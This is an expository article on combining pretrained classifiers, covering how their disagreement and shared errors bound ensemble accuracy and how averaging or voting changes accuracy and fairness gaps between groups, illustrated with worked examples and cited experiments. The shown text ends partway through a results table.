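# Combining Pretrained Classifiers, and What Their Disagreements Reveal about Errors in Different Groups

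## Base models, groups and how two classifiers can differ

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. People often combine several classifiers for the same task, because equally accurate classifiers may make their mistakes on different inputs. Suppose a hospital tests two programs that label photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign on the same 1,000 patients, and each gets 850 right. Both are wrong on 90 patients, only the first is wrong on another 60, and only the second is wrong on a different 60. The diagnosis for 120 patients would then depend on which program the hospital used. Such disagreements are common in practice. In *Muffin*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared two skin-lesion networks on a badly served group of patients and found that exactly one of the two was right on about 16% of the images.

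Changing only the random starting values of a network's last layer can produce such a pair. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, varied only those values while training 50 copies of each of four network designs on each of five sets of medical images. Of the 1,000 resulting models, only two differed significantly in accuracy from the best copy of the same design. Yet the share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound figure needs some caution, because copies of one design differed there by as much as 16 points in measured accuracy without the difference being statistically significant. The copies may appear equally accurate partly because there were too few images to detect a difference.

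A hospital that has both skin-lesion programs can combine them instead of choosing one. The *base models* are the already trained classifiers being combined. An *ensemble* is a set of base models whose outputs are combined by a fixed rule, such as averaging their probabilities or taking a vote. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a "deep ensemble" as a set of neural networks trained independently on the same data from different random seeds, with their outputs usually averaged. A *head* is a small trained model that makes the final prediction from the base models' outputs or internal features.

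The base models stay *frozen* while a head trains, which means that their parameters, the numbers learned in their own training, do not change. Freezing saves computation. It also keeps each base model's answer to a given image the same, so two frozen models make the same errors on a set of patients whichever head is trained on top of them.

### Groups of people and groups of examples

The 90 patients on whom both programs fail may not be a random sample of the 1,000. They might be mostly old, or mostly dark-skinned. Researchers who study this form their groups in two different ways.

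Demographic groups sort people by an attribute such as age, sex or skin tone, regardless of each person's correct label. Groups can also be defined by combining the correct label with a *spurious feature*, which goes with the label in most training data but does not determine it. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) illustrates this with cows and camels. If most camels in the training photographs stand in a desert, a network can learn to identify camels by the sand, and camels on grass form a small group on which that cue fails. Two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. Each group contains only one label, so a new photograph's group can't be known without knowing its correct label, whereas a patient's age is usually on file.

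A *minority group* is one with few training examples, while a *disadvantaged group* is one for which a model is less accurate or gives worse outcomes, whatever the group's size. The two often coincide, but CivilComments, a collection of comments that models classify as toxic or non-toxic, is an exception. LaBonte and colleagues found that standard training did worst on toxic comments that mention an identity, such as a race or religion, even though the training set has more of these (17,784) than toxic comments that don't mention one (12,731).

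The simplest measure of unequal treatment is the *accuracy gap*, the accuracy in the better-served group minus the accuracy in the worse-served one. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group, and it is the usual measure when there are four or more groups. Two other measures, both fairest at zero, compare how often the model gives each group a positive outcome, such as a job interview or a referral to a specialist. Schweighofer and colleagues compute the *statistical parity difference* as the share of the advantaged group that receives the positive outcome minus the same share in the other group. The *equal opportunity difference* is the same subtraction, restricted to people whose true label is positive, such as patients who have a melanoma.

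A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a model decides which patients to refer to a skin specialist, and 200 of 1,000 older patients have a melanoma but only 50 of 1,000 younger ones do. In both age groups it refers 80% of those with a melanoma and 10% of those without, so the equal opportunity difference is zero. But the model refers 240 older patients and 135 younger ones, which is a statistical parity difference of 10.5 points, while its accuracy is slightly lower for the older group, at 88.0% against 89.5%. If the referral rate for patients with a melanoma stays equal across the groups, and so does the rate for those without, the 10.5-point gap can disappear only if the two rates are the same, which would make the model useless. More generally, Schweighofer and colleagues note that equal rates of positive predictions and equal error rates can be incompatible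 when the true outcome is more common in one group. Few people would call the gap unjust in this example, since the older patients have four times as many melanomas, but they might judge the same gap in hiring quite differently.

### Two standard test tasks

Experiments on spurious features often use two image tasks that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up with four groups each in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

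CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is sex. The 162,770 training images include 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. A standard network with standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds from one photograph collection onto backgrounds from another, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% in the worst group.

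The averages can be this high because the rarest group makes up about 1% of the training data in both tasks. If test data have the same mix, a model could misclassify every member of that group and lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy. The two ways of forming groups are also connected in CelebA. If "blond" is the positive class, accuracy on blond men is the true positive rate for men, so the equal opportunity difference between the sexes is accuracy on blond women minus accuracy on blond men.

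Those accuracy figures come from 2019 networks, but the tasks are still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group and average accuracy on both, and adds a version of Waterbirds that corrects wrong labels in the original. A few wrong labels distort accuracy most in small groups. The CelebA test set has 180 images of blond men, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

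### Four outcomes for two models

For an example with a known answer, two classifiers can both be right, both be wrong, or split, with one right and the other wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, arrange the counts in a two-by-two table. For the two skin-lesion programs it looks like this:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
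| **First model right** | 79% (both right) | 6% (only the first right) |
| **First model wrong** | 6% (only the second right) | 9% (both wrong) |

Only the first model is right on a share *b* of the examples, only the second is right on a share *c*, and both are wrong on a share *d*. The first model's error rate is *c* + *d* (the bottom row), the second's is *b* + *d* (the right-hand column), and their average is (*b* + *c*)/2 + *d*.

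On a two-class task, two models that predict different classes cannot both be right, and they cannot both be wrong either. So *b* + *c* is exactly the *disagreement rate*, the share of examples on which the two predictions differ. The share *d* is the *shared error*. This gives

average error = ½ × disagreement rate + shared error.

For the skin-lesion programs, half the 12% disagreement rate plus the 9% joint error rate gives the 15% average error rate. The identity follows from counting errors, so it holds however the models were trained, whether or not their errors are independent, and within any group of examples as well as the whole set. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) state it in one line in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* and credit it to earlier work by Lacasse and colleagues. In their version, the two models are drawn at random from a larger collection,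 so averaging over pairs extends the relation to an ensemble of any size.

In this identity, the disagreement rate is much easier to measure than the shared error. As *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) points out, disagreement does not depend on the labels, so anyone can run both models on unlabelled images and count the differences. Measuring shared error requires the right answers. A hospital could track disagreement every day on incoming patients, but it would have to wait for biopsies to measure shared error.

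With more than two classes, two models can be wrong in different ways: one takes a melanoma for a mole and the other takes it for a wart. Split the shared error into a part *s*, where both give the same wrong answer, and a part *t*, where they give different wrong answers. The disagreement rate is now *b* + *c* + *t*, and the average error becomes

average error = ½ × disagreement rate + *s* + ½*t*.

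Half the disagreement rate is a lower bound on the average error, because neither *s* nor *t* can be negative. Adding the whole shared error to this bound, as in the two-class formula, now gives a result that is too high by half of *t*. If *b* and *c* are 6% each, *s* is 5% and *t* is 3%, each model errs on 14% of examples, and the lower bound is 7.5%.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) keeps the identity exact by following Kuncheva and Whitaker and counting a disagreement only where exactly one model is right. The formula then holds for any number of classes, but counting disagreements now requires labels, and the appeal of the quantity was that it could be computed without them.

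For recent language models, *t* often seems to be small. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. For such a pair, the two-class identity is almost exact, and comparing the models' answers alone reveals almost none of their shared errors.

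### The most that choosing between models can achieve

Suppose someone picks one of the two models for each patient and always picks a correct one when there is one. They would get every split case right, and the remaining error would be the shared error, where both models are wrong. No method that always returns one of the two models' answers can do better. For the skin-lesion programs, the error rate would be 9% instead of 15%.

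On a two-class task, choosing the correct model whenever the two disagree gives an error rate below their average error rate by half the disagreement rate. Compared with the *better* model, the reduction is the smaller of *b* and *c*, which can be much less. For example, if one model is right everywhere the other is right, and also on another 20% of examples, the two disagree on that 20%, but choosing between them gains nothing over always using the better one.

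Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the same ceiling for any number of models: accuracy cannot exceed one minus the rate at which all of them are wrong together. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, the best of the 15 language models that Chen tested answered 85.0% of the questions correctly, and a perfect chooser would have reached 97.0%. On an easier mix of questions, the two figures were 92.3% and 96.7%. Chen tested four automatic choosers on this easier mix, and the best recovered 9% of the available gain, with a confidence interval that included zero. Chen attributes this to the wording of a question carrying little information about which model will get it right.

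The ceiling applies only to methods that return some base model's answer. A head that takes internal features as input can give an answer that neither model gave, and so can averaging when there are three or more classes.

Shared errors matter to the people being classified, beyond their effect on accuracy. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) imagine three companies and ten excellent candidates, with each company wrongly rejecting two. Each company's error rate is 20% whichever two it rejects, but if all three reject the same two, those candidates get no offers, while if each rejects a different pair, every candidate still gets an offer. On all eleven datasets in the study, the three commercial systems available for the task failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent,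 given each system's error rate.

### Three groups, one identity

Because the identity holds inside every group, it also governs comparisons between groups. Here are three invented groups on a two-class task:

| Group | Disagreement rate | Shared error | Average error | Error with perfect choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| C | 6% | 24% | 27% | 24% |

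The models err four and a half times as often on group C as on group A, but they disagree equally often on both. An auditor who had only the disagreement rates would focus on group B, where disagreement is highest, and could not tell A from C. B's high disagreement is partly good news, because on most of the examples that one model gets wrong, the other is right. In C, one model can correct few of the other's errors.

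The gap between two groups' average errors is half the difference in their disagreement rates plus the difference in their shared errors. Between A and B, 7 of the 9 points come from disagreement, so a perfect chooser would shrink the gap to 2. A and C have the same disagreement rate, so their 21-point gap comes entirely from shared error and a perfect chooser would not change it.

A group like C can arise in ordinary circumstances. Two networks trained on the same celebrity photographs may both have learned the pattern that men are not blond, in which case they will wrongly agree about many blond men. Lockfisch and colleagues found cases in their medical images that the copies of a network consistently got wrong while agreeing with one another. Toups and colleagues found that skin-lesion models agreed more on darker skin, whether they were right or wrong. How often real groups resemble C,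 and how often B, is an empirical question, because the disagreement rate alone does not determine the average error. With two classes and a disagreement rate of 6%, the average error can be anything from 3%, if the models are never wrong together, to 97%, if they are never right together.

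## Averaging and voting

Unlike a perfect chooser, the simplest real ensembles don't require knowing in advance which model is right about each patient, because they apply one fixed rule to every example.

In *averaging*, each base model gives a probability for every class, and the ensemble predicts the class with the highest mean probability. In a *majority vote*, each base model contributes only its most probable class, and the class with the most votes wins. The two rules can give different answers. If three models put the probability that a lesion is malignant at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the mean is 0.57, so averaging gives "malignant", but the vote is two to one for "benign". Averaging lets one confident model outweigh two less confident ones, whether or not it is right. With two models and two classes, a vote ties whenever the models disagree, while averaging follows the model whose probability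 is further from 0.5.

Averaging can also pick a class that no member ranked first. Suppose one model gives three skin conditions probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The means are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the ensemble predicts the second condition.

Both rules combine outputs, so the base models can have different designs, but all of them must run on every new example. Merging weights instead averages the parameters of several networks to produce a single network, which takes no more computation to run than one of the originals. This requires matching architectures, because every parameter in one network needs a counterpart in the others. Even then, merging can fail because two separately trained networks may compute the same feature in different neurons, and averaging those neurons destroys the feature. The results below apply only to combined outputs.

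### What averaging gains

For squared error, the gain from averaging has an exact formula. Let *y* be 1 if the lesion is malignant and 0 if it is benign, let *pᵢ* be model *i*'s probability of malignancy, and let *p̄* be the mean of these probabilities. Each model's deviation from the truth splits into two parts:

*pᵢ* − *y* = (*pᵢ* − *p̄*) + (*p̄* − *y*).

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*p̄* − *y*). Over all the models, the deviations *pᵢ* − *p̄* sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel. What remains is

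mean of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² = (*p̄* − *y*)² + mean of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²,

or, rearranged,

error of the average = average error − spread of the members around their average.

If two models give a malignant lesion probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 of being malignant, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.36, which average 0.185. The average prediction, 0.65, has a squared error of 0.1225, and the difference of 0.0625 is the spread. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error over a set of examples, and lower is better. The formula holds for every example, so it also holds for the Brier score of any group.

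If the two models output only 0 or 1, we get the identity from the previous section. Where they disagree, their average is ½ and the spread is ¼. The Brier score of the average is therefore the average error minus a quarter of the disagreement rate, which equals the shared error plus a quarter of the disagreement rate. For the two skin-lesion programs, this score is 12%.

A similar decomposition holds for other common measures of error. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, write it for any strictly convex loss, a class that includes squared error and the negative log-likelihood that classifiers usually minimise in training. The log-likelihood version defines *predictive diversity*, which Schweighofer and colleagues use to compare groups:

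predictive diversity = log(mean probability of the true class) − mean of log(probability of the true class).

Predictive diversity is never negative, because the logarithm is concave. For the two models above and a malignant lesion, the log of the mean is log 0.65 = −0.431. The logs of 0.9 and 0.4 are −0.105 and −0.916, with a mean of −0.511, so the predictive diversity is 0.080. If the lesion is benign instead, the models gave the true class 0.1 and 0.6, and the predictive diversity is −1.050 − (−1.407) = 0.357. The same predictions therefore have more than four times the predictive diversity when the confident model is wrong. A group can thus have high predictive diversity partly because some models are confidently wrong about it. Unlike the spread in the squared-error formula, predictive diversity can't be measured without labels.

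This dependence on the label disappears if the ensemble takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one, as in a decomposition by Wood and colleagues described in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). For the same two models, the combined probability of malignancy is 0.71, and the gain in log-likelihood is 0.168 whichever diagnosis is correct.

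All these gains are relative to the *average* member. If the lesion is benign, the average prediction of 0.65 has a squared error of 0.42, which is lower than the models' mean squared error of 0.485 but much higher than the second model's 0.16. The average prediction also gives the wrong diagnosis, even though the second model was right.

### Three voters and two groups

Voting has no such guarantee, and can be less accurate than the average member. Suppose three models make independent errors and each is right on 60% of a group's examples. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the vote is right 64.8% of the time. In general, if each model has accuracy *p*, the vote has accuracy 3*p*² − 2*p*³. In a second group, where each model is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35.2% of the time, so voting widens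 the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 29.6.

Adding voters makes this worse. With eleven voters, the two accuracies are about 75% and 25%, and they approach 100% and 0% as the number of voters grows. The 100% limit is the better-known half of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which says that a large enough jury of independent, better-than-chance jurors is almost always right.

The vote's error can also be written in terms of shared errors, with no assumption of independence. Let *D* be the shared error averaged over the three pairs of models, and *F* the share of examples on which all three are wrong. Adding up the three pairs' shared errors counts an example once if exactly two models are wrong and three times if all are. On a two-class task, therefore,

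error of the vote = 3*D* − 2*F*.

Kim uses this count to calculate when a vote of three models is more accurate than its best member. In the 60% group, *D* is 16% and *F* is 6.4%, which gives the expected 35.2% error. Errors that only one model makes do not appear in the formula, because the other two models outvote it.

### Why real voters gain less

Real classifiers rarely err independently, because they often learn from overlapping data and a blurred photograph can mislead all of them. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case in language models that issue trading signals. If the models' errors had been independent, a three-way vote would have been 64.9% accurate. It was actually 59.9% accurate, about the same as a single model.

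By a standard formula, *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent voters. The three trading signals had a correlation of 0.96, so they were equivalent to 1.03 independent signals. Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent attempts (*Model Capability Dominates*, 2026). This effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, however many voters are added (*Odds Law*, 2026).

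Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured dependence in 174,384 votes by 28 language models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They modelled each vote as a hidden score that falls above or below a cutoff. Between openly available models of different families, the hidden scores' correlation averaged about 0.6. With that correlation, in their model, even an infinitely large committee whose members are each right 80% of the time would be wrong about 14% of the time. The same dependence would limit how much voting harms a badly served group. For the 60% and 40% groups, their formula gives accuracies of about 63% and 37% with infinitely many voters, a gap of 26 points instead of the 100 expected with independent votes.

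Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. Li and Hai found almost no gain from a vote over three samples from the same model. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had language models predict how individual people would vote. In the worst-served group, five runs gave no detectable improvement over one. Anthropic's Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the people.

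Different models can make the same errors, and a vote among them can be less accurate than the best one alone. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that were both wrong on a four-option question chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Kim tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 language models. The vote beat the trio's best member in 9.95% of trios on a general knowledge and reasoning test, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that require combining several documents. Cases where the two weaker models outvoted a correct best model were about three to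 four times as common as cases where they corrected its error.

The comparison somewhat favors the best member, because Kim identified that member using the same questions. When Kim chose it on half the questions and tested on the other half, the three shares rose to about 16%, 13% and 3%. Still, in most trios the vote did no better than the model that looked best.

### When a badly served group can gain

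In the three-voter calculation, every example in a group was equally hard. Suppose instead that in the 40% group, each model has a 60% chance of being right on two thirds of the examples and is always wrong on the rest. The average accuracy is still 40%. But a vote of three is right on 64.8% of the first kind and none of the second, which raises the group's accuracy to 43.2%. As more voters are added, it approaches 66.7%.

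Voting can also lower accuracy for a group that looks well served. If the models are always right on one third of the group's examples and right 40% of the time on the others, their average accuracy is 60%, but a vote of three lowers it to 56.8%. Voting would shrink the gap between these two groups from 20 points to 13.6. *Odds Law* states more generally that when the members of a large committee err independently on any given example, the vote fails on exactly those examples where a member is right less than half the time. A group's average accuracy does not show how many such examples the group contains.

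Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, turned this into a condition that they call *competence*. For each example, let *W* be the share of members that are wrong. An ensemble is competent if, for every *t* between 0 and ½,

P(*t* ≤ *W* < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ *W* ≤ 1 − *t*).

With *t* = 0.3, for instance, examples on which 30% to just under 50% of the members are wrong must be at least as common as examples on which 50% to 70% are wrong. Theisen and colleagues prove that a competent ensemble's vote has an error no higher than its members' average error. Comparing the vote with a randomly chosen member shows why. Where 70% of the members are wrong, the random member is right 30% of the time and the vote is always wrong, so the vote loses 30 percentage points of accuracy. Where 30% are wrong, the vote gains 30 points. Competence ensures that the total gains are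 at least as large as the total losses.

Without competence, the vote's error can be almost twice the members' average error. Suppose 49% of the members make no errors and the other 51% all misclassify the same 10% of the examples. The average error is 5.1%, but the vote's error is 10%. Such cases seem to be rare. Theisen and colleagues found competence in nearly all their image, text and tabular tests. The violations on two small language datasets were slight and may be noise.

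But an ensemble can be competent on a whole dataset and not in a small group. In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026) therefore apply the condition to each group separately, using only its positive cases, such as patients who have the disease. If the condition holds in a group, voting finds at least as large a share of these cases as the average member does. They prove that it holds when members' errors are independent and every member finds more than half of the cases. On two medical datasets, no group reached competence when the required minimum share was below one half. So voting can in principle rescue a 40% group, but their results suggest that it would be unwise to count on it. Even among competent groups, voting can increase inequality, because one group may gain more than another.

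### Disagreement relative to error

Competence rules out harm but does not say how much a vote helps. For that, Theisen and colleagues divide the disagreement rate by the average error, which gives the *disagreement-error ratio*. They compare it with the improvement rate, the fraction of the average error that voting removes. For a competent ensemble and *K* classes,

ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(*K* − 1)/*K*) × ratio − (3*K* − 4)/*K*.

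With two classes, the lower bound is simply the ratio minus one. By the two-class identity, the ratio exceeds one exactly when the shared error is less than half the average error, so a vote is certain to help when most errors are not shared. Applied to the three invented groups of the previous section, assuming a large ensemble that is competent in each group and whose pairs have the rates given there, the bounds are:

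| Group | Average error | Disagreement rate | Ratio | Possible error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 6% | 1.00 | 0% to 6% |
| B | 15% | 20% | 1.33 | 0% to 10% |
| C | 27% | 6% | 0.22 | 21% to 27% |

Voting must remove at least a third of group B's errors but can remove at most 22% of group C's.

The range for A is too wide to be very useful. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, tightened the upper limit. On a two-class task, competence implies that the vote's error is at most twice the average shared error of a pair. For networks that fit their training data perfectly, they conjecture that the factor is 4/3. In their comparison across datasets, all but one of the ensembles of such networks were consistent with this. The smaller factor would lower group B's limit from 10% to 6.7%, but they tested the conjecture on whole datasets, not on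 groups.

In six of the eight settings that Theisen and colleagues plotted, the improvement rate increased almost linearly with the ratio. Large networks that fit their training data perfectly usually had lower ratios than smaller networks and gained less from voting. An ensemble of 25 copies of the language model BERT had a ratio below one on all seven tasks tested. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, had high ratios even when the trees fit their training data perfectly.

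### Adding diversity on purpose

Training an ensemble's members to disagree more can help small networks but often hurts large ones. Abe and colleagues tested this on 574 ensembles by adding a term to the training objective that either encouraged or discouraged differences between the members' predictions. Encouraging differences improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the strongest encouragement lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Discouraging differences left 74% of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

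The squared-error formula helps explain this. Suppose two strong models both give a malignant lesion a probability of 0.99, and training for diversity pushes one of them down to 0.60. The spread rises from 0 to 0.038, but the average error rises from 0.0001 to 0.080, so the error of the average rises to 0.042. Diversity would help if it appeared only where the models were going to be wrong, but a training method that could find those examples would already be an error detector. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble got most of the examples right where their methods increased diversity the most. Large networks are confident and correct on most inputs, so added diversity can do more harm to their predictions.

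An ensemble can also gain diversity without weakening any member, for example by combining different network designs. Among more than 1,000 ensembles with members of similar quality, Abe and colleagues found that those with mixed designs did slightly better than those made of copies of one design. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which differed little from one another.

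Later work mostly supports this. *Model Capability Dominates* tested language models on competition mathematics and gave each voter a different reasoning strategy to make their errors less alike. This did not help, and the underlying model's accuracy mattered far more. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) found that increasing diversity alone did not improve ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images. Kim's results also show that diversity scores can easily mislead. One common-sense measure, the share of questions that at least one model in a pair gets wrong, had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error, so choosing the most "diverse" trio largely meant choosing the weakest models.

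*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Zhang and Bottou in which an ensemble of small networks did about as well as one larger network on familiar data but clearly beat it on data unlike the training set. This suggests that separately trained networks pick up useful features that a single one misses. One way to encourage this is to train each new network mainly on the mistakes of the earlier ones. *From the Loss Landscape* warns that when few mistakes remain, the new network is likely to learn additional spurious features instead, and it considers how to produce useful diversity in general an open problem.

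## What averaging does to each group

Two large experiments on image classifiers produced results that seem to conflict about who gains from averaging. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) found that averaging helped most on the classes and groups where a single network did worst. Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that averaging often widened the gap between groups of people. Both teams also measured how much the networks in an ensemble differed, and those measurements explain most of the apparent contradiction.

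### Larger gains in the worst classes

Ko and colleagues used the simplest kind of ensemble. Its members had the same design, training data and settings, and differed only by chance in their starting values, the order of the training images, and changes to those images such as flips and crops. For each of several designs, they trained 20 networks on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes such as "otter" and "motorcycle", and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They then compared the ten classes on which a single network was most accurate with the ten on which it was least accurate.

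On CIFAR100, averaging raised accuracy in the worst classes by 14% to 29% of its original value, depending on the design, and in the best classes by only 1% to 4%. In absolute terms, the worst classes gained 7.1 to 12.9 percentage points and the best 1.1 to 3.5. Results for two of the designs show the pattern on both datasets:

| Design and dataset | Ten best classes | Ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|
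| ResNet18, CIFAR100 | 92.0% → 94.2% | 49.7% → 59.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR100 | 91.5% → 92.9% | 44.4% → 57.3% |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 84.2% → 86.6% | 16.6% → 24.8% |
| VGG16, TinyImageNet | 89.2% → 90.3% | 26.2% → 38.7% |

Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but the worst classes kept improving slowly as the ensemble grew towards 50. Adding snow, noise or distortion to the CIFAR100 test images increased the effect. The relative gain in the worst classes was 20% at the lightest setting and 40% at the heaviest.

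How uneven these gains look depends on the measure. The best classes have few errors to remove, so their accuracy cannot rise much. However, the ResNet18 ensemble on CIFAR100 cut errors by 27% in the best classes and 19% in the worst. The best classes had the larger percentage reduction in four of the six designs. Chance may also exaggerate the gain in the worst classes. If one network happens to do badly on a class, that class is more likely to rank among its worst ten, and other networks will tend to do better on it even without averaging.

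Ko and colleagues studied groups defined by a spurious feature using CelebA, where blond men are rare. Averaging 20 networks raised accuracy on all faces from 92.0% to 94.0%, and on blond men from 9.44% to 21.80%, or from 17 to about 39 of the 180 in the test set. A single network trained by Sagawa and colleagues reached 41.1% in its worst group, so differences in training can matter more than averaging.

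Gains on tabular data were much smaller. Ko and colleagues averaged ten decision trees that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Among people who earned more than that, accuracy rose from 59.89% to 59.99% for white people, did not change for Black people, and rose from 48% to 51.84% for people in the "Other" race category. The last gain may amount to one more person classified correctly, since 48% is 12 people out of 25.

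### Disagreement in the best and worst classes

Averaging can only help where the members' predictions differ. For ResNet18 on CIFAR100, Ko and colleagues found that two networks predicted different classes on 7.8% of images in the best classes and 39.9% in the worst. On TinyImageNet, the rates were 9.2% and 33.2%. The correlation between disagreement and the accuracy gain from averaging was 0.98 on CIFAR100 and 0.93 on TinyImageNet.

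The TinyImageNet figures reported by Ko and colleagues suggest that the poor results in the worst classes came from a systemic failure, although the researchers concluded otherwise. Two ResNet18 networks agreed on about 67% of images in the worst classes, but a single network was right on only about 17%. If the other copies were about as accurate, two networks gave the same *wrong* answer on at least half of these images. Averaging 20 copies left three quarters of the images misclassified.

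The disagreement-error ratio from the previous section also helps explain why averaging removed a larger share of the errors in the best classes. For ResNet18 on CIFAR100, the ratio is about 0.97 in the best classes and 0.79 in the worst. The networks disagree far more in the worst classes, which gives averaging more to correct, but they also share more errors there.

Most of the disagreement seems to come from the order of the training images. Varying only that order made training runs differ about as much as varying everything, while varying only the starting values or the random image changes had little effect. In most combinations tested, ensembles that varied only the order even had a smaller gap between the best and worst classes. This may depend on the high learning rates that Ko and colleagues used, which make each network more sensitive to the images it sees first.

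### Wider gaps between groups of people

Schweighofer and colleagues grouped people by age, sex and race rather than by the class being predicted. They trained 1,000 networks, with five ensembles of ten for each combination of five network designs and four prediction tasks. Three of the tasks were to predict age (under 40 or not), sex, or race (white or non-white) from photographs in the FairFace collection. The fourth was to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. They tested the face networks on FairFace and on a second collection, UTKFace. Across the tasks, test collections and pairs of groups compared, there were 15 combinations.

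For age prediction on FairFace, averaging ten networks raised accuracy by 2.2 points, to 81.6%. But the statistical parity difference between men and women also grew by 2.2 points, to 19.4, and the equal opportunity difference grew by 1.7 points. Among men, the ensemble produced more true positives and fewer false positives, so the share of men it labelled positive stayed the same. Among women, it produced fewer false positives but no additional true positives, so the share of women it labelled positive fell.

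The larger statistical parity difference therefore came partly from correcting mistakes about women, for whom accuracy also improved. The larger equal opportunity difference is harder to defend, because among people who should receive a positive prediction, only men became more likely to get one.

Other combinations gave mixed results. These are changes in percentage points, and a negative change in either difference means a fairer result:

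| Photographs | Predicted attribute | Groups compared | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Age | Sex | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace | Age | Race | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| FairFace | Sex | Age | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| FairFace | Race | Age | +1.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| UTKFace | Race | Age | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |

The last two rows use the same networks, yet the statistical parity difference fell on one collection of photographs and rose on the other. Across all 15 combinations, the equal opportunity difference rose in nine, fell in four and stayed the same in two, although many of the changes were too small to mean much. The largest changes were all increases. On chest X-rays, where averaging improved performance only slightly, the largest change was a 0.8-point rise between age groups. Most of the change came from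 adding a second network to the first. Where averaging affected fairness, the effect was stronger with larger networks.

### Testing whether diversity is the cause

To explain these differences, Schweighofer and colleagues measured predictive diversity, the gain in log-likelihood from averaging, separately for each group and label. Among people with the same true label, predictive diversity differed clearly between groups where averaging had changed fairness, and differed little where it had not. Part of this link is true by definition, since a group with higher predictive diversity must gain more in log-likelihood, but it took experiments to show that accuracy and fairness followed the same pattern.

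The team then manipulated diversity using FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The networks had to distinguish T-shirts from shirts, and every input contained two pictures. One group's inputs showed the same picture twice, while the other's showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment, so a network could learn to rely on either or both. As expected, the networks differed more on the second group. Averaging raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but also raised the equal opportunity difference from 8.0 to 13.3 points. Nearly all the improvement went to the group with two different pictures, on which the networks already performed better.

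In a second experiment, every input paired a picture with random noise. For one group, the researchers blended a second picture of the same kind of garment into the noise. The more visible this picture was, the more the networks differed on that group and the more averaging widened the gap:

| Share of second picture in the blend | Accuracy gain from averaging | Equal opportunity difference, single networks | Equal opportunity difference, ensemble |
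|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |
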